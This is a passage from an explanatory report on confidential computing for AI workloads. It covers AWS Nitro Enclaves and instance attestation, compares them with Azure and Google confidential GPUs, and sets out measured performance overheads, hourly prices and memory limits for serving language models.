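Enclaves work best when a small piece of code handles a very valuable secret, such as a cryptographic key. The code that signs a payment needs little memory and no GPU, and an administrator who copied its key could sign fraudulent payments. According to Kazuya, AWS said at re:Invent 2025 that Visa and Mastercard use enclaves for payment processing and Coinbase uses them for digital wallets.

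AWS also offers a ready-made enclave application for websites at no extra charge. It keeps the private key for a site's security certificate inside an enclave, and AWS states that no user can view or export the key. An attacker who broke into the web server could misuse the site while they had access, but couldn't copy the key and use it to impersonate the site later.

Tokenisation is also a good fit for an enclave. Here it means replacing a name or card number with a random code, and is unrelated to the tokens of a language model. Anyone who can read the table that links the codes to the original values can undo the replacement, so the table belongs in the enclave.

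The hospital could combine this with a GPU by having an enclave replace patients' names with codes before a model on the parent instance's GPU processes the text. This offers less protection than a confidential GPU, because the hospital's administrators could still read the medical details, and an unusual case might identify a patient even without a name.

Small AI models can run entirely inside an enclave. *Privacy-Preserving AI-Enabled Decentralized Learning and Employment Records System* (2026) describes a language-processing program that extracts skills from documents. The program processed batches of ten files in about 9 to 10 seconds in an enclave and 10 to 15 seconds on a local machine. This shows that such a program can run at a useful speed in an enclave, but because the two machines differed, it doesn't show how much the enclave slows the program down.

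Document search may be suitable too. Chrapek and colleagues found that a system combining a database with small models that rank its results ran only 6 to 7% slower under TDX.

AWS has published a medical demonstration with MedGemma 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights that can interpret text and images such as chest X-rays. The model runs in an enclave on a machine without a GPU, and KMS releases the key to its weights after attestation.

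AWS warns that the demonstration isn't suitable for production or clinical use. Users type their questions on the parent, which stores the questions and answers in a database outside the enclave. The parent's administrators can therefore read the patients' data, although they can't see the model's weights. To protect that data too, a hospital would need the doctor's laptop to encrypt each question for the enclave, and the enclave to encrypt its answer.

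The demonstration also runs the enclave in debug mode to show its log messages. According to QEMU, this mode sets the enclave's fingerprints to zero, so a key server can't use them to check that the enclave is running the approved program. A real service would have to turn debug mode off.

An enclave can also help with models far too large to run inside it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that receives encrypted prompts in an enclave, forwards them to an outside model provider over a secure connection and signs a record of the exchange. Administrators of the gateway's parent instance can't read the prompts, but the model provider can.

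## What does AWS offer for protecting GPU workloads instead?

AWS protects GPU workloads on its ordinary instances. It says the Nitro System, which underlies all its GPU machines, gives AWS staff no way to read a customer's instance or the data sent to a GPU. Since September 2025 it has also offered EC2 Instance Attestation, which lets customers lock out their own staff and prove it. As of early December 2026, AWS didn't appear to offer NVIDIA's confidential mode on any machine, so customers have to trust AWS's own hardware and software.

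### How the Nitro System keeps AWS staff out

On a conventional cloud server, the hypervisor runs on the same main processor as the networking, storage, monitoring and management software, which administrators log in to maintain.

AWS moved these jobs one by one onto separate Nitro cards. According to Kazuya's transcript of AWS's 2025 talk, this left the main processor with only a small hypervisor, which assigns cores and memory to instances and keeps them apart. The hypervisor has no command line and doesn't accept remote logins. A security chip guards the server's firmware against unauthorised changes.

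AWS staff maintain servers through a fixed set of administrative commands. AWS says that it checks and logs every use of these commands and that none of them can return customer data. This design makes some faults harder to fix, because engineers can't examine them on the live server and have to work with the customer to reproduce them on separate debugging hardware.

AWS makes the same claim about data that customers send to a GPU or another AI chip. The protection is always on, costs nothing extra and needs no code changes. It covers every instance with an NVIDIA GPU or with Trainium, AWS's own AI chip, because they all run on the Nitro System.

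GPUs on AWS apparently run in ordinary mode, without the firewall that NVIDIA's confidential mode puts between the GPU and the hypervisor. The data is therefore safe only if the hypervisor and the Nitro cards contain no function that reads it.

AWS also encrypts main memory on its newer processors, starting with its own Graviton2, AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake. This helps against someone who steals a memory module. It may not stop a hostile hypervisor, because that would require locking the hypervisor out of each instance's memory separately. AWS mentions per-instance keys only where the customer has turned on SEV-SNP.

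### What AWS promises in its contract

AWS added the claim to its service terms in 2023. According to the clause, which AWS (2023) quoted in a statement that May, AWS personnel have no technical means to read, copy or change customer content on a Nitro instance. The clause also covers attached network disks, but only if they are encrypted. In 2026 slides, Wilson still describes the commitment as legally binding.

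The clause could give a hospital grounds for a claim against AWS if the promise turned out to be false, but it doesn't help the hospital find that out. The logs of administrative commands go to a system that AWS's Nitro team manages. Customers can't inspect the servers either, because the May 2026 service terms require EC2 customers to waive any right of physical access (AWS, 2026).

### What NCC Group examined

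In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review its claims. The report by Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition, assesses seven of them:

- AWS staff can't log in to the server beneath an instance.
- Administrative commands can't reach customer content on it.
- Staff can't read content on the server's local disks or on encrypted network disks.
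- Staff can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation.
- AWS always logs their use.
- Servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

NCC Group concluded that the design fully supports all seven. For example, an operator needs a digital token to issue an administrative command. The token works only for particular resources and soon expires, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. The reviewers also concluded that a malicious insider couldn't secretly add unauthorised functions to the system, even with an operator's or developer's access.

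This was a design review. The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, read internal documents and watched shared screens. They ran no hands-on tests and didn't examine in detail how AWS had built any component. They state that they can't confirm the finished system matches its design. The scope excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro cards and their software, and physical security. None of the seven claims mentions GPUs.

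AWS doesn't always mention these limits. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes NCC Group's finding with its qualifier, "As a matter of design". But at re:Invent 2025, the presenter said only that the reviewers had found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims.

The review is good evidence that AWS designed a system without staff access and took insider threats seriously, but much weaker evidence about the code running on a GPU server in December 2026, more than three years later.

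AWS has since done more to check the software that separates instances. It introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine at re:Invent 2025 with Graviton5, then its newest CPU, according to *Nitro Isolation Engine*, an abstract for a 2026 session. Wilson's slides describe 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the engine enforces isolation without logical errors and lets no unauthorised information flow between VMs.

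This kind of proof is stronger than testing, and it covers an area that NCC Group left out. But it applies only to the code that AWS verified, so a customer still needs evidence that a particular server is running that code. The slides also don't specify which GPU machines use the engine.

### EC2 Instance Attestation, step by step

Nitro's restrictions on AWS staff don't stop a customer's own administrators from logging in to an instance and reading its data. Before AWS launched EC2 Instance Attestation, customers could build an instance that didn't allow logins, but nobody could verify that a given instance had been set up that way (AWS, 2025).

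Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to analyse a partner hospital's records on an AWS GPU machine. The partner agrees only if nobody at the first hospital can read the records.

1. The first hospital writes a recipe for a machine image. It starts from a minimal version of Amazon Linux and adds only the NVIDIA driver, the model software and whatever they need. It leaves out every program that allows someone to log in, rather than just disabling it. It also makes the file system read-only and adds a firewall.
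2. KIWI, an open-source tool, builds the image from the recipe. The result is what AWS calls an Attestable AMI (Amazon Machine Image), which comes with a reference hash. According to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the hash covers the image's entire contents, including its applications and boot process.
3. The partner encrypts its records with a key in KMS, AWS's key service. It writes the reference hash into the key's policy, so that KMS will decrypt only for an instance with matching measurements.
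4. The first hospital starts a GPU instance from the image with NitroTPM turned on. NitroTPM, AWS's version of a TPM, measures the instance as it starts.
5. A program in the instance creates a pair of encryption keys. It then uses a tool described in AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* to request a document containing the measurements and the public key. The Nitro hypervisor signs this document.
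6. The instance sends the document to KMS, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, KMS encrypts its answer with the instance's public key, so that only this instance can read it.
7. The instance decrypts the records and processes them on the GPU. It can encrypt the results before sending them back.

The partner should inspect the recipe, build the image itself and check that the hash matches. It should also keep control of the key policy. If the first hospital's administrators could rewrite the policy, they could let an ordinary machine use the key.

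KMS checks attestation documents automatically. Customers who use another key server must build their own software to receive, read and validate them. A separate feature, External Key Store, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside AWS's data centres. With either option, customers must still trust AWS, because it signs the attestation document and runs the machine on which the data is decrypted.

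As with SEV-SNP, the measurements can't reveal a later break-in that affects only running memory, and a carelessly built image can still pass. But a change that survives a restart alters the next measurements.

AWS's William Yap said at re:Invent 2025 that the GPU is inside the instance's protected boundary. The reference hash covers the NVIDIA driver because the driver is part of the image. It can't cover firmware stored on the GPU, and AWS's description of the process includes no signed report from the GPU. The partner therefore gets evidence about the software in the instance but has to trust AWS about the GPU.

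AWS also suggests using the feature for federated learning, in which several hospitals train a model without pooling their patient data. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends only the weights to a central machine, which combines them. Attestation lets every hospital check that the central machine runs the agreed program and that no participant can log in to it.

### Which GPU and Trainium instances support it?

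In AWS's own talk, Yap said that "many" GPU instances and Trainium2 could use NitroTPM, but the other presenter later said that the new launch was supported across all instance types. The transcript is automatic and may contain mistakes, so customers should not assume that every instance type is supported, and should confirm that their chosen one supports NitroTPM before they build an image for it.

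By December 2025, the feature was available in all of AWS's commercial regions and in GovCloud, its regions for US government work. That is much wider availability than Google's confidential A3, which is offered in three zones.

It is also available on machines with more than one GPU. AWS's P7-Rubin instances, which became generally available on 1 December 2026, can run models of up to about a trillion parameters, according to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026). A model that size wouldn't fit on any confidential GPU machine that Azure or Google had on general sale. Buck doesn't mention attestation, so customers need to check whether the P7 machines support it.

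### Does any AWS machine offer NVIDIA's confidential mode?

No AWS GPU instance appeared to offer confidential computing mode on its GPUs in early December 2026. AWS rents out GPUs that support the mode, including the H100, but customers can't turn it on from inside an instance because the host controls the setting.

AWS's G7e machines use the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, the same GPU as Google's confidential G4. NVIDIA's 2026 page on its work with AWS, *Accelerate Innovation in the Cloud*, says the Nitro System secures AI workloads on the G7e. It doesn't mention confidential mode for the G7e or for AWS's B300 and GB300 machines.

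AWS offers SEV-SNP only on CPU instances. Customers turn it on when they launch an instance, as Canonical's *Launch and attest AMD SEV-SNP instances with Ubuntu 24.04 on AWS* explains, and can then request an attestation report signed with AMD's key. They cannot get such a report for a VM with a GPU, and NVIDIA's confidential VMs need SEV-SNP or TDX on the CPU side.

AWS once planned to go further, announcing with NVIDIA in 2024 that it would offer the Grace Blackwell GB200. According to ITPro's *AWS customers will be able to build multi-trillion parameter LLMs*, a customer would start a Nitro Enclave from within a GB200 instance. KMS would send the key for the model weights to the enclave, which would pass it securely to the GB200. AWS staff would never be able to see the key, the weights or the training data.

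This would have given an enclave the direct connection to a GPU that enclaves otherwise lack. There is little sign that AWS delivered it:

| Announced for the GB200 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs running on Nitro | Available in a newer version, the GB300 |
| KMS releases keys after attestation | Available, but for the whole instance |
| An enclave that communicates directly with the GPU | Not listed; enclaves communicate only with their parent instance |
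| Encryption between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs | No recent announcement confirms that customers can use it |

This outcome fits AWS's decision to keep enclaves small.

AWS's position didn't change at re:Invent 2026. On 1 December, AWS released two kinds of machine with Rubin GPUs, one of which uses the Vera Rubin NVL72. Microsoft had previewed bare-metal confidential computing on the same NVIDIA system two weeks earlier. Haranas reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, listed "enhanced security through Nitro" in the keynote as a reason to run NVIDIA GPUs on AWS. Neither that report nor Buck's announcement mentions a confidential mode there.

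### Is this equivalent to a confidential GPU?

AWS presents the Nitro System as confidential computing. The main objection is that AWS, which a customer may want to exclude, also designs the protection and signs the evidence for it. On a confidential GPU machine with SEV-SNP or TDX, AMD or Intel vouches for the CPU and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. To deceive customers, a cloud provider offering such a machine would need one of those companies' signing keys or a flaw in the chips, while AWS would need only its own key.

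The attestation document also contains little information about AWS's part of the system. It has several registers, each holding a measurement of part of the start-up process. The first two normally record the initial boot code, which AWS controls. But AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that they always hold constant values so that the company can update the code safely.

This keeps the hospital's key policy from breaking whenever AWS fixes a bug. But those two values would also stay the same if AWS replaced its boot code with a malicious version. The hospital can verify its own software in detail, but it has to trust the AWS software beneath it.

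AWS argues that nobody can avoid trust altogether. In the slides, Wilson states that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and argues that engineers should give customers good reasons for that trust. Wilson cites restricted hardware, the lack of logins, the contract, outside review and mathematical proofs.

Azure and Google customers also rely on chip makers whose firmware is partly closed, and on provider software inside the VM that they can't fully inspect. Google's G4 is closer to AWS's approach because it relies on Google's virtual TPM instead of a report from AMD. But NVIDIA still signs the G4 GPU's report, and the hypervisor doesn't have the key to the VM's memory.

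The reply also leaves out the value of dividing trust between companies. On Azure, Microsoft runs the servers but can't sign reports as AMD, which could sign a false report but doesn't run the servers. AWS both runs the servers and signs the reports, so a single order from its management, or from a court with power over it, could in principle change the system and keep the evidence looking normal. The NCC Group report argues that AWS has no commercial reason to access customer data, which is probably true but less reassuring to a foreign hospital worried about the US government.

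The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition partly favours AWS. It requires a hardware-based, attested TEE but does not restrict who makes the hardware or signs the evidence, and AWS's cards and security chip are hardware.

But an ordinary EC2 instance doesn't meet the definition by default, because nobody has attested it. AWS's statement that confidential computing is "always on" uses the term more loosely than the Consortium has since November 2022. An instance with attestation comes closer but still falls short on a normal reading, because a TEE is supposed to protect data from the hypervisor and the owner of the infrastructure. An AWS GPU instance relies on AWS's hypervisor to behave correctly, so the design protects data more convincingly from AWS's employees than from the company itself.

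How much this matters depends on whom the customer is worried about:

| Possible attacker | AWS GPU instance with attestation | Confidential VM with an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own administrators | Kept out if the image allows no logins | Kept out if the image allows no logins and the attestation covers it |
| One dishonest employee of the provider | No route in, according to AWS's design and NCC Group's review of it | The CPU and GPU block access from the host |
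| The provider itself, or a government that can compel it | Could change AWS's software without changing the evidence | Would need hostile code inside the VM or a flaw in the chips |
| Someone who taps the link between CPU and GPU | Could probably read the data | Would see ciphertext |

For a company that mainly wants to prove that its own engineers can't read users' prompts, AWS offers most of what a confidential GPU would provide, and on much larger machines. EC2 Instance Attestation isn't enough if the customer's rules require that the provider be technically unable to read the data, because AWS itself supplies the only evidence about its own access.

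## What does confidential mode cost in speed and money?

Confidential mode can reduce a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to about 40% when it runs language models. The GPU still computes at close to full speed, but moving data and commands in and out takes longer. How much this delay reduces output depends largely on the serving software. At 2026 list prices, Azure charged the same for its confidential H100 machine as for the most similar ordinary one, while Google added roughly 11 to 17% to the price of its A3 machine, depending on how the customer bought it.

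### Where the time goes

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who tested a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs in June 2026. They ran each test once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off, using the same GPUs and identical model files. They traced the lost time to three kinds of traffic.

Data moving between the VM and the GPU has to be encrypted and passed through the bounce buffer. Large transfers were limited to about 10 gigabytes per second because only one CPU core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. Using more threads didn't help, and using 16 cut the upload speed by almost half. In a separate test, uploads reached only 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, sending a 70-gigabyte model to the GPU takes 7 to 20 seconds instead of less than 2. This delay hardly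 affects a service that loads its model once and keeps it on the GPU.

Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds every time the CPU submits a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU. A model may need nearly 200 submissions to produce one token, so these delays can add up.

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs also have to encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. This encryption reduced the bandwidth between them by 11 to 18% and made short messages about four times slower.

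| Operation on the B200 server | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Upload from the VM to a GPU | 51.6 GB/s | 3.5 GB/s, or about 10 GB/s in another test |
| Submit one kernel | 3.45 microseconds | 15.7 microseconds |
| Short write from one GPU to another | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds |
| Exchange of results among four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |

Confidential mode didn't raise power consumption. When it slowed a GPU, the GPU used less power because it spent more time waiting. Confidential mode also took up a fixed 700 megabytes of GPU memory.

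### How software turns microseconds into a 40% loss

Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model generating text. Each step adds one token to every request and runs 181 kernels. When the CPU submitted the kernels one by one, a step took 2.64 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.36 in confidential mode. They then used a CUDA graph, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start all of them with one command. With the graph, a step took 2.50 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.59 in confidential mode.

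Real serving programs don't get the full benefit. vLLM records its graph in pieces, with a break at every attention layer, so it still makes about 185 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds each, those should add around 2.2 milliseconds to each step. The researchers measured 2.28 milliseconds when they ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on one B200 with eight requests at a time. Output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, a loss of 33%.

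SGLang, another popular serving program, lost even more for a different reason. After each step, the CPU copies the new tokens back from the GPU. On an ordinary machine, the GPU starts the next step during the copy. In confidential mode, the program waits for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. With Qwen3-8B, the loss was 34% at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64.

The researchers removed most of this loss with changes to the software:

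- They moved the copying to a separate worker thread, so the GPU no longer had to wait for it.
- They stopped SGLang from requesting pinned memory, a fast type of main memory that the confidential VM didn't support.
- They gave SGLang a different clock for choosing the fastest version of each kernel, because confidential mode disables the usual timer to prevent attackers from learning about a program from its timing.
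- They used full CUDA graphs.

The worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched ordinary mode. With the changes, Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 ran within 1% of its ordinary speed at every load from 1 to 32 requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median speed loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink, but it was small in normal use. MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, ran about 3% slower on eight GPUs and 1.5% slower on four when generating answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of only 256 tokens, the slowdown was around 14%, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while processing the prompt, which takes a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so it is better not to split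 a model across more GPUs than necessary. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13% longer with 16-bit arithmetic or a tuned mixture-of-experts model, and 24% longer for a dense model with 8-bit arithmetic.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits when the reported loss is small, but their study is carefully designed and includes the bad results as well as the good ones. A bigger problem for Azure and Google customers is that neither company appeared to sell a confidential B200 machine in early December 2026. The worker thread also wasn't yet standard in the serving programs, so anyone hoping for a loss of 1 to 3% would first need to check that their version has it.

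### An H100 that customers can rent

The best evidence for the machine Google sells is *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (July 2026). They ran Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on an a3-highgpu-1g in Iowa, with and without confidential mode. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion for each token. All three researchers work at Anonym, an advertising company owned by Mozilla that doesn't rent out confidential machines.

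In one experiment they sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 per second for Mistral and 5 for Qwen:

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second, ordinary | 1,459 | 994 |
| Total tokens per second, confidential | 1,239 | 820 |
| Loss of throughput | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Increase in time to first token | 21.8% | 27.8% |

The paper reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower, confidential throughput. The gaps in the table are instead relative to ordinary throughput, as in the B200 study.

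Mistral's time to first token was 280 seconds in ordinary mode and 341 in confidential mode, far longer than any GPU takes to read a prompt. The published speeds imply answers of about 1,000 tokens each, which means the server was finishing only about 1.5 requests per second while 10 arrived. The queue kept growing, and users spent nearly all of that time in it. The extra delay therefore mostly reflects the lower throughput and can't be used to estimate how long a doctor would wait on a server with spare capacity.

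The other experiment avoids this problem by keeping a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finishes. With 100 requests in progress, Mistral reached 1.54 requests per second in ordinary mode and 1.32 in confidential mode, a loss of 14%. Qwen levelled off at 1.01 and 0.84, a loss of 17%.

Qwen's performance also stopped improving sooner in confidential mode, at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. At 40 or 50 requests the gap shrank to about 10%, because both machines were full. A hospital that tests its service with a handful of users could miss this slowdown until a busy morning. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic.

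They didn't measure what caused the slowdown. Each token took about 4.6 milliseconds longer for Mistral and 2.9 for Qwen. That is close to the 2.28 milliseconds that unmodified vLLM lost per step on the B200, so submissions and copying probably explain much of the loss here too. If so, the same software changes should help on an H100, although none of these studies tested them on one.

### Earlier tests found smaller losses

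Vendors and customers often quote a loss of under 7%, a figure that dates from 2024. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran vLLM on an H100 NVL, the version Azure uses, and on an H200 NVL. With the GPU's confidential mode on and off, they measured the output for one request at a time, then the number of requests per second at the GPU's full load.

| GPU and model | Loss with one request | Loss at full load |
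|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| H100, Phi-3 14B | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| H100, Llama 3.1 70B | None measurable | None measurable |
| H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| H200, Phi-3 14B | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| H200, Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The time to first token rose more, by 18 to 26% for the two smaller models, but this added only 5 to 11 milliseconds, too little to notice.

The study concludes that larger models have almost no overhead, but its evidence for this is weak. The researchers compressed the 70-billion-weight model to 4 bits per weight, or about 35 gigabytes, so that it fit on one GPU. An H100 NVL can read 3,900 gigabytes per second, enough for at most about 111 tokens per second, but the model produced only 2.5. The compression software was evidently so slow that a few extra milliseconds per token made no difference. The B200 tests are better evidence that a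 large model can run with little loss.

Several of the researchers work at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, and the GPU marketplace io.net helped fund the study. But other groups got similar results. Chrapek and colleagues measured a 4 to 8% overhead on Azure's confidential H100, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 with TDX that the overhead shrinks as batches and prompts grow.

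### Switching between models is much slower

These tests all kept one model on the GPU. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, at the University of Murcia and IBM, studied a service that offers several models but has only one H100, so it has to keep swapping them. They used three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each 20-minute test, requests came at irregular intervals, in sudden bursts, or at a rate that rose gradually to a peak and then fell.

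Confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. The loss came from loading models, because each model had to pass through the bounce buffer every time it was loaded. Once a model was loaded, the GPU processed requests at the same speed in both modes.

Whether this matters depends on how long users will wait. With a 40-second limit, the confidential machine answered about 50% of requests in time and the ordinary one 70%. With an 80-second limit, both answered more than 90%. The hospital could avoid the problem by giving each frequently used model its own machine, or by collecting requests for a rarely used model and processing them together.

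### Why the studies disagree

| Study | GPU | What it ran | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | H100 and H200 | One model at a time, 2024 version of vLLM | 0–9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, 2025 | H100 | Three models taking turns | 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | B200 | One model, unmodified software | 33–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | B200 | One model, tuned software, long answers | About 1–3% |
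| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | H100 | One model, heavily loaded | 14–17.5% |

The newest GPU has some of the worst results because the delay for each step is roughly fixed, so it takes a larger share of the time on a faster machine. An extra 2.28 milliseconds lengthens a 4.5-millisecond step by about half, but a 22-millisecond step by only about a tenth. The same effect helps explain why the H200 usually lost more speed than the slower H100 in 2024, and why small models tend to lose more than large ones.

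Model-serving software has also become faster on ordinary machines, partly by letting the GPU work while the CPU copies results. Confidential mode removes the gain from this overlap unless someone adapts the software. Programs from 2024 probably overlapped less work, so confidential mode would have slowed them less.

Some differences come from how the tests were run. Asad and Grunseid switched off the protection on both the CPU and the GPU, while Zhu and colleagues describe switching only the GPU's mode. If the CPU's protection stayed on throughout, Zhu's figures leave out any slowdown it causes. An earlier test can also leave a GPU in a bad state. One early run on the B200 server showed a 16% loss, but after a restart the loss was 2%.

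A customer running unmodified software on an H100 under heavy load can reasonably start by assuming a performance loss of about 15%. The loss could be twice that or more for a small model with few users on a fast GPU, and close to zero after tuning.

### What the machines cost per hour

| Machine and way of buying it | Confidential | Nearest ordinary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Azure NCC40ads, East US 2, on demand | $6.98 (November 2026) | $6.98 (May 2026) |
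| Google a3-highgpu-1g, on demand | Not sold | $11.06 (June 2026) |
| Google a3-highgpu-1g, Flex Start | About $5.30 (May and June 2026) | About $4.79 (May 2026) |
| Google a3-highgpu-1g, Spot, Iowa | About $2.99 (June 2026) | $2.55 (June 2026) |
| Google g4-standard-48, on demand | $4.50 plus fees (see below) | $4.50 (May 2026) |

These are US list prices for Linux, without disks, network traffic or negotiated discounts.

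On Azure, the confidential machine costs the same per hour as the ordinary one in East US 2, according to the price tracker CloudPrice (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5*). The customer gets slightly less for that price, because the confidential machine lacks accelerated networking and has a local disk of 800 GiB, compared with 3,576 GiB on the ordinary machine according to Microsoft's *NCads H100 v5-series*. CloudPrice lists the confidential machine in four regions, including Central US and South Central US at $7.89 an hour, so it has spread beyond the two launch regions.

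Google charges a separate confidential fee for the GPU, each vCPU and each GiB of memory. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* gave these Flex Start rates in June 2026, which add up as follows for the A3:

$0.457 for the GPU + 26 × $0.00119 for the vCPUs + 234 × $0.000104 for the memory = $0.51 per hour

That is 11% more than the ordinary Flex Start price, which is one-eighth of the $38.32 listed for an eight-GPU A3 in *加速器优化型定价*, Google Cloud's price list for GPU machines. For Spot, the fee is $0.44, which adds 17% to the price on another tracker's page, *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g*. Spot prices can change every 30 days. Google's own list in May worked out to $4.51 per GPU for the eight-GPU machine, so $2.99 is only a rough guide.

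The A3 looks cheaper than Azure's machine, but Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists only two provisioning options for the confidential version, Spot and Flex Start. Spot machines are too unreliable for a continuous service, and a Flex Start machine can run for at most seven days. A hospital running a service all year would have to replace its machine every week, attest the new one and reload the model.

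The G4 is available on demand. Google waived the fees for confidential mode during the preview but said it would charge them from general availability, which came on 7 August 2026. The fees are a confidential computing surcharge and an NVIDIA licence fee. The June price list had no entry for the G4. If Google applied the SEV rates it charged for other machines, the surcharge would be about $0.40 an hour before NVIDIA's fee. A customer could therefore budget around $5 an hour and ask for the current price.

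### From hourly price to cost per token

A customer who knows how fast the ordinary machine runs a model can estimate the cost in confidential mode:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × ordinary tokens per second × (1 − loss))

The loss is written as a fraction, so 15% is 0.15. For Mistral-7B on Google's A3, using Flex Start prices and the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, the ordinary machine costs $4.79 per hour and produces 1,459 tokens per second, or 5.25 million per hour. That works out to $0.91 per million tokens. The confidential machine costs $5.30 per hour and produces 4.46 million tokens in that time, or $1.19 per million.

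| Mistral-7B on an A3 | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.79 | 1,459 | $0.91 |
| Confidential, as measured | $5.30 | 1,239 | $1.19 |
| Confidential, if tuning cut the loss to 1% | $5.30 | 1,444 | $1.02 |

Confidential mode therefore adds 30% to the cost, because the customer pays more for each hour and needs more hours. Tuning would remove well over half of the increase, if it works as well on an H100 as on a B200. On Azure, where the hourly price is the same with or without confidential mode, a 15% loss of speed would raise the cost per token by 18%.

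Idle time can matter far more than either. The calculation assumes the machine is always busy. If the hospital's doctors keep it busy a quarter of the time, the cost in confidential mode rises to $4.75 per million tokens. A 1,000-token answer would still cost about half a cent.

The formula can't yet give a figure for the G4, because none of these studies tested an RTX PRO 6000 in confidential mode. The G4's hourly price is lower than Azure's, but a customer would have to measure its speed before concluding that its tokens are cheaper.

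### Does a 70-billion-weight model fit?

Customers can use these machines only if their models fit in memory. Suppose the hospital wants to run a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each. The weights take up 70 gigabytes. The remaining memory has to hold the attention cache, which stores results computed for every token in the input and output so that the model doesn't have to process those tokens again.

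For each token, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token needs:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes

The last column of this table assumes that the serving software keeps a tenth of the GPU's memory free for the driver, intermediate results and CUDA graphs.

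| Machine | GPU memory | Left after the weights | Tokens that fit | Tokens with a tenth kept free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCC40ads | 94 GB | 24 GB | 73,000 | 45,000 |
| Google a3-highgpu-1g | 80 GB | 10 GB | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Google g4-standard-48 | 96 GB | 26 GB | 79,000 | 50,000 |

All the users share this space. If each doctor's conversation takes up 4,000 tokens, Azure's machine can hold 11 at once, the G4 can hold 12, and the A3 can hold only one. Confidential mode reserved 700 megabytes on the B200. If it reserves the same amount on these GPUs, each machine would have room for 2,100 fewer tokens, which would matter only on the A3.

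The hospital could fit more tokens on the A3 by compressing the weights to 4 bits each. That would free another 35 gigabytes and raise the theoretical limit from 30,000 tokens to about 137,000, though the model's answers might get slightly worse. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would double the number of tokens that fit on any of the machines. The G4 has the most room, but its memory is slower than an H100's, so each answer would probably take longer to generate.

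### What one GPU rules out

The same 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes up 140 gigabytes and doesn't fit on any of the three machines. Azure's ordinary series includes a two-GPU size that could run it, with 188 gigabytes, but Microsoft lists only one size in the confidential series. MiniMax-M2.7, which ran with so little loss on four B200s, needs about 115 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight.

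Training reaches the memory limit with much smaller models. A common method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight to hold the weight, its correction and the running averages that guide the correction, so a model with 7 billion weights would need about 112 gigabytes. Customers can still fine-tune such a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged.

In confidential mode, keeping part of a model in main memory is a poor way around the limit. If 10 gigabytes of weights don't fit on the GPU and must be fetched for every step, the transfer alone takes a second at 10 gigabytes per second. A single user then gets at most one token per second, about a fifth of reading speed.

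## Who runs confidential GPU workloads in these clouds, and why?

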